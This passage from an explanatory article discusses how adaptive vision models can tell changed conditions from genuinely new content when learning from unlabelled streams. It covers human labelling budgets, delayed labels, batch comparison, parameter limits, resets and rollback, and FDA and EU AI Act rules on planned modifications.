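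If all the tenants in the training data were British and a fifth of the current ones are American, the probability that "first floor" means the ground floor has risen from 0% to 20%. This isn't covariate shift, because the relation of input to meaning has changed, and it isn't new content either. The text alone doesn't determine a correct decision for the gate. Identical messages get identical scores, so any detector that reads only the message has an AUROC of 50%.

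Learning from such a message without a label makes things worse, because entropy minimisation strengthens the British reading for everyone. A correction from an American tenant isn't safe to generalise either. If the assistant learns that "first floor" means the ground floor, it will send plumbers to the wrong floor for four tenants out of five.

More context can turn this back into an ordinary change of conditions. Suppose the same tenant wrote "faucet" earlier in the conversation. If the training data contained even a few American tenants, the model could have learned that "first floor" usually means the ground floor for people who write "faucet". More American tenants then make that combination more common but don't change its meaning. So whether the shift affects only the inputs or also their meaning depends on how much of the conversation counts as the input.

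Sometimes the missing context is who is speaking. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed racial slur, which people consider less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A word list removes both uses. A gate that considered the speaker could distinguish them, but it would have to infer or store information about people's race. Dodge and colleagues consider it ethically questionable to determine the identity of a document's author.

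Accents can change the meaning of a sound in the same way. A New Zealander's "pen" can sound like "pin" to listeners from elsewhere. If the caller says that a pen is stuck in the drain, the recogniser may write "pin" instead. It has often processed that sound, and the sentence is an ordinary repair request, so neither would get a high novelty score.

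## What can a designer do when the detector cannot decide?

When the detector cannot decide, the designer has to bring in information from elsewhere or build the learner so that a wrong decision does less harm. A better novelty score won't help if the input itself is ambiguous. The words "first floor" don't show which floor a tenant means, and an unlabelled stream of roadside data can fit two opposite explanations equally well.

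### Asking a person about a few images

Besides admitting or blocking an image, a gate can hold a doubtful one, so that the camera learns nothing from it until a person has looked at it. But people can check only a small share of the stream. *Segmentation Assisted Incremental Test Time Adaptation in an Open World* (Sreenivas and Biswas, 2025) sets a budget of ten questions per 1,000 images. The earlier gate, which was right 70% of the time on a stream with 5% new content, blocked 320 images in every 1,000, and 285 of them showed vehicles. If a person checked ten of the blocked images at random, about nine would show vehicles, and the camera could then learn from those with correct labels. The other 310 blocked images would remain undecided.

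Labeling a few images can still help with the images that nobody checks. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same kind of unsorted mixture as SCONE. A person labels each selected image with a known class or "none of these". The classifier then trains on the familiar images, and a separate detector learns to tell the original training images from those marked "none of these".

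To choose the images, the method calculates how each one would change the parameters if the model trained on its own guess. Call this gradient g, and let ḡ be the average gradient for the labelled training images. The method finds the direction v in which the differences g − ḡ are largest overall, and gives each image the score

((g − ḡ) · v)².

A high score means the image would change the model in an unusual way. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with random noise as the changed condition and pictures of textures as the new content. The threshold accepts 95% of ordinary familiar images.

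| Method | Human labels | Accuracy on noisy familiar images | New images admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE | 0 | 85.6% | 37.2% |
| Human feedback | 100 | 86.6% | 22.2% |
| Human feedback | 500 | 90.0% | 7.5% |
| Human feedback | 1,000 | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| Human feedback | 2,000 | 91.1% | 3.6% |

The first 500 labels bring most of the benefit. 1,000 labels raised accuracy from about 85% to 88.3% with a second source of new content and to 90.6% with a third.

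The new images in the test came from the same collections as those the person had labelled. A camera tested this way would already have labelled images of deer when it photographed more deer, so the result wouldn't show how it handles an animal missing from the labelled images, such as a horse. Bai and colleagues also don't report how many noisy familiar images the detector rejects, so the false-block rate is as uncertain here as it was for SCONE.

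### Which images are worth a question?

In Bai and colleagues' tests, requesting labels for the images closest to the detector's threshold worked worst. Of 100 such images, 44 were familiar and unchanged, and only six showed new content. The 100 highest-scoring images included 57 familiar images under changed conditions and 43 with new content, which is close to the mix an update gate needs. The detector wrongly admitted 41.7% of new images after training on the near-threshold labels, compared with 22.2% after training on labels for the highest-scoring images.

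Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024), in *CONCLAD*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their method extends incDFM, the detector that compares an image's error under the old descriptions with its error under a new one, so that it can handle several new classes at a time. People label some of the ambiguous images (0.625% or 1.25% of all images, depending on the test), and the method labels the most confident 20% of its novel predictions itself. The average AUROC was 99.3% on satellite images and 96.0% on a set of ImageNet categories, but only 80.6% on CIFAR-100 and 73.6% on plants. The average over the four tests fell by 2.4 points when people labelled the most novel images instead of the ambiguous ones, and by 3.9 points when they labelled random images.

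The two methods define "ambiguous" differently, so there is no general rule for choosing which samples to ask about. CONCLAD also depends heavily on the labels it generates itself. Without them, its AUROC on the satellite images dropped to 75.6%.

Rios and colleagues do not address changes in the appearance of old classes, and they leave the combination of new classes and changed conditions to future work. If their method flagged a foggy van as novel, a person would correctly label it "van". But the method permanently adds descriptions only for new classes, so the next foggy van would look just as novel.

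Sreenivas and Biswas test both changes together, using CLIP on paintings and other renditions with a fifth of the classes withheld. The confidence scores for known and unknown classes overlapped heavily, so asking a person whenever confidence was low often meant asking about familiar images. Their module, SegAssist, therefore adds a check. CLIP matches each part of the image to one of its five best guesses or to "background", and the system asks a person only if more than 95% of the pixels are matched to background.

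The results below are harmonic means of the accuracy on known and new classes, for CLIP with its parameters unchanged.

| How the system chooses its questions | Share of images labelled | Paintings | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 32.5% | 49.6% |
| Low confidence | 1% | 70.6% | 62.9% |
| Low confidence and mostly "background" | 0.5% | 63.1% | 52.6% |
| Low confidence and mostly "background" | 1% | 71.2% | 64.1% |
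| Low confidence and mostly "background" | 1.5% | 76.0% | 69.0% |

Asking about uncertain images makes a large difference, while the extra check adds about one point. But the system uses each answer to add a class, which the confined camera must not do. The camera's operator would use the answer "deer" to keep the image out. The answer "van" would be just as useful, because it would release an image that the gate was holding.

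Random questions also let an operator estimate how many images are blocked by mistake. If an operator checks 200 randomly chosen blocked images and 160 show vehicles, then about 80% of all blocked images are false blocks, give or take five or six points. A sample chosen for its unusual scores can't give that estimate. An operator could set aside part of the budget for this check and repeat it in fog and in clear weather.

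### When the answer arrives late

The studies above assume that an answer is available as soon as the system needs it. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) examines when a continual learner should request a label and what happens if the label arrives late. The learner processes images in batches of 64 and may request one label in a limited share of the batches. It favours batches with many confident predictions, assuming the model is then stable enough to benefit from a correction. Within a selected batch, it requests a label for the image whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of a slowly updated copy of the model.

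With about one label for every 320 images, a vision transformer's error on sketches fell from 66.8% to 59.1%. The timing of the labels contributed to the drop. Across two image sets and two networks, the average error was 55.7% with this method and 58.0% with the same number of labels spread evenly over the stream.

The next table shows the error when labels arrive late, with one label for every two batches.

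| Delay in batches | ResNet-50, renditions | Transformer, renditions | ResNet-50, sketches | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3% | 43.4% | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 71.9% |
| 200 | 54.6% | 70.5% | 66.2% | 93.0% |

A delay of 50 batches is 3,200 images, or about three days on a road with 1,000 vehicles a day. With that delay, the transformer did slightly worse on sketches with labels than without them, even though the labels were still correct. Huzaifa and colleagues attribute the damage to the learner having changed by the time the labels arrived, and they suggest giving older labels less weight. ResNet-50 was much less sensitive to the delay, so an operator would have to test the network actually in use.

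A simpler precaution is to stop learning while a question is unanswered. In another test, where only a fifth of the batches had labels, the learner skipped training on the rest, and its average error rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%. This suggests that a camera could learn only from batches in which a person has checked at least one image, with little loss of accuracy. However, every image in these tests belonged to a known class, and the update rule cannot use the answer "none of these".

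### Judging a batch instead of a single image

Without human input, a gate can compare each image with the others from the same hour, since fog affects them all and a new kind of object usually appears in only some.

Suppose vehicles score about 0.2 for novelty on a clear day and a deer scores 0.6. Fog adds 0.4 to both scores. One gate blocks any image that scores above 0.4. Another blocks only images that score more than 0.3 above the median of their batch.

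| Batch of 20 images | Scores | Fixed threshold | Comparison with the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, 19 vehicles and a deer | 0.2 and 0.6 | Blocks the deer | Blocks the deer |
| Fog, 20 vehicles | 0.6 | Blocks every vehicle | Admits every vehicle |
| Fog, 19 vehicles and a deer | 0.6 and 1.0 | Blocks everything | Blocks the deer |
| New site, 20 tractors | 0.6 | Blocks every tractor | Admits every tractor |

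The batch comparison gets the first three cases right. In the last case, the operator has moved the camera to a farm road, where the light, background and traffic differ from those at the old site. The 20 tractors have the same scores as the 20 vehicles in fog, so any rule based on these scores must give both batches the same result.

Correcting the features instead of the scores leads to the same problem. Yang and colleagues, whose method DOCO applies one correction to a whole batch, describe the features roughly as

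features = content + δ,

where every image in the batch has the same δ. Suppose a feature averages 0 for lorries in training. Tractors differ from lorries by 3 on this feature, and the light at the new site adds 1, so a batch of tractors averages 4. If the learner attributes the whole difference to δ and subtracts 4, the tractors end up at 0, exactly where lorries should be. The correction has removed the evidence that they are new.

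The assumption can also fail when a change in conditions affects only one image. Headlight glare, for example, may make one image of a van look unlike the rest of its batch, and the gate then blocks it as if it showed a deer. Huzaifa and colleagues also assume that one kind of shift dominates each batch, which they call an oversimplification for many real settings.

Photographs of the empty road could provide a warning, because fog or a new site changes them but a passing deer does not. They can't show whether the traffic is new, but the gate could pause updates and request a review when they change suddenly. The crew could also record that it has moved the camera. The system then doesn't need to infer the move from pixels, and can hold all updates until someone has looked at a sample from the new site.

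### Limiting what an update can change

A designer can also accept that some new content will get past the detector and restrict what the learner can do with it. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) sort test-time methods by what they adjust: the model, the inference, the normalisation, the sample or the prompt. Methods of the last three kinds can leave most of the original network unchanged.

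Suppose the camera's final layer is frozen and has four outputs, for "car", "van", "lorry" and "motorcycle". TENT's normalisation updates and DOCO's prompts change the features that reach this layer, but neither can add a fifth output. The camera therefore can't gain a "deer" category, however many images of deer the gate admits.

A model with a frozen final layer can still become worse at the categories it already has. Suppose one feature measures length, with an average of 1 for vans and 3 for lorries, and the frozen layer classifies anything above 2 as a lorry. If updates on deer reduce the feature's scale from 1 to 0.6, the average lorry falls to 1.8 and is classified as a van, even though the layer's boundary hasn't moved.

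This kind of damage can be severe even without new classes. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested this on long streams of ImageNet photographs, all of known classes, with corruptions that changed gradually. On the easiest streams, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 34.1% accurate without adaptation and 3.9% accurate with TENT, even though TENT trained only the scales and shifts.

Limiting how far the parameters can move may matter more than limiting which ones can move. On the medium streams, EATA was 35.4% accurate with its penalty on changes to important parameters and 1.1% without it, compared with 17.3% for the unadapted model. Adapting can reduce accuracy even with the penalty. With a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on these streams and the unadapted model 42.0%.

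Freezing the network doesn't confine a model like CLIP in the same way. Sreenivas and Biswas add a new class by putting its name on the list that CLIP compares images with, which requires no change to the image parameters. To confine such a model, the designer also has to lock the list.

When updates are restricted to a prompt or a small set of scales and shifts, the operator can store every version in little space. The operator can also recover the original model exactly by deleting the prompt or restoring the original values.

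### Going back to an earlier version

RDumb, a method from Press and colleagues, returns to the original parameters after every 1,000 updates, without checking whether anything has gone wrong. Between resets, it adapts with EATA's filters but without its penalty. The table gives accuracy on the gradually changing streams, and the last column also includes two shorter tests.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of all five tests |
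|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| BN Adapt | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% | 28.9% |
| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 9.2% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% | 19.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% | 35.5% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% | 37.9% |

RDumb had the best average, ahead of methods designed specifically for long streams. RDumb reached 50.2% on the medium streams with the vision transformer that EATA made worse. These results strongly support including resets in any learner that trains on its own predictions.

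A reset limits how long a mistake can last, but it doesn't prevent the mistake. In the earlier two-class example, the model misclassified the car as a van after the fifth update. If the operator resets the model after every four updates, the car never crosses the boundary, but with a reset after every ten, the model misclassifies the car in half the batches.

A suitable reset interval also depends on the traffic. RDumb resets after 1,000 updates, which at a batch size of 64 means 64,000 images, or 64 days on a road with 1,000 vehicles a day. Whatever the camera learned from deer in the first week could affect its answers for another eight weeks. But resetting after every 1,000 images would erase what it learned about fog before the training had helped much, judging by Niu and colleagues' results on short streams.

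*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, also argues that one reset interval is unlikely to suit every case and objects to the drop in accuracy after each reset.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead resets only some of the model's layers, and does so when the model seems close to collapse. Its accuracy averaged 38.3% over easy, medium and hard tests. The same method averaged 35.9% with the best fixed interval, 20,000, and only 7.7% with an interval of 1,000. An interval that suits one method can therefore work very badly for another. Adaptive timing helped most on the hard test, where accuracy was 21.4% against 17.2%.

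Partial resets keep some of what the model has learned. In a separate comparison, resetting a fixed half of the layers gave 37.9%, while resetting a fifth gave 35.4%. But full and partial resets both remove useful changes along with harmful ones, because neither separates the effects of the fog from those of the deer. The learner will also make the same mistakes again if the gate keeps admitting the same images.

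An operator with some labelled photographs could be more selective about what to discard. The camera would save a dated copy of its parameters each day, and the operator would test each copy on photographs of all four vehicle types in clear weather and in fog. If Thursday's copy failed, the camera would return to Wednesday's instead of losing everything it learned that season. The test set should also include deer, since a model can be accurate on vehicles and still be falsely confident about deer. If the gate has a moving centre or threshold, the operator has to restore that too, or the old model would run with a gate fitted to the new one.

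### Agreeing the changes in advance

Regulators face a similar choice when a product changes after they have assessed it. The product can't adapt quickly if every change needs a new assessment, but if no change does, the original assessment will soon be mostly out of date. The United States and the European Union both let the maker describe some changes beforehand.

In the US, the maker of a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market the device. In its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration asks the maker to describe the planned modifications, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and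 the device stays within its intended use.

For example, a company might make software that finds lung nodules on CT scans from two scanner models. It could plan to add a third scanner model, and specify how many labelled scans it will use for testing and how many nodules the software must find. If the software passes, the company can release the update under the plan. Detecting blood clots in the lungs would be a new diagnosis, which would normally change the intended use and so require a new submission.

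The new scanner corresponds to familiar content under changed conditions, and the new diagnosis to new content. The guidance bases this distinction on the device's purpose, not on how unusual a scan looks. The match isn't perfect, because a scanner that the plan doesn't cover can also require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Where the line falls between the two also depends on how the intended use is worded. "Finds lung nodules" and "flags abnormal chest scans" put it in different places, just as "dog" and "animal" did for the photograph of a cat.

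The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after its release, a change doesn't count as substantial when the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

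The article distinguishes changes the provider planned from those it did not, and doesn't mention new content or changed conditions. The difference between a new scanner and a new diagnosis matters under the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which covers unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. Unplanned learning from a new scanner would therefore require a new assessment only if it affected compliance, while learning an unplanned diagnosis would probably alter the purpose. Medical devices must also satisfy separate EU rules.

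Both schemes suit a learner that improves in planned steps better than one that changes with every batch. The maker can let a copy learn in the background and test it before release, while patients and doctors use the last approved version. The tests need labelled scans from the new scanner, so people still have to label them. The plan also can't specify what to do about a change that nobody foresaw.

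For a planned change, the gate may not need a novelty detector to recognise the conditions. A CT file normally records the make and model of the scanner, so the software can check whether the plan covers that scanner. But no field shows that a patient has a disease outside the software's list, so recognising that still needs a detector or a doctor.
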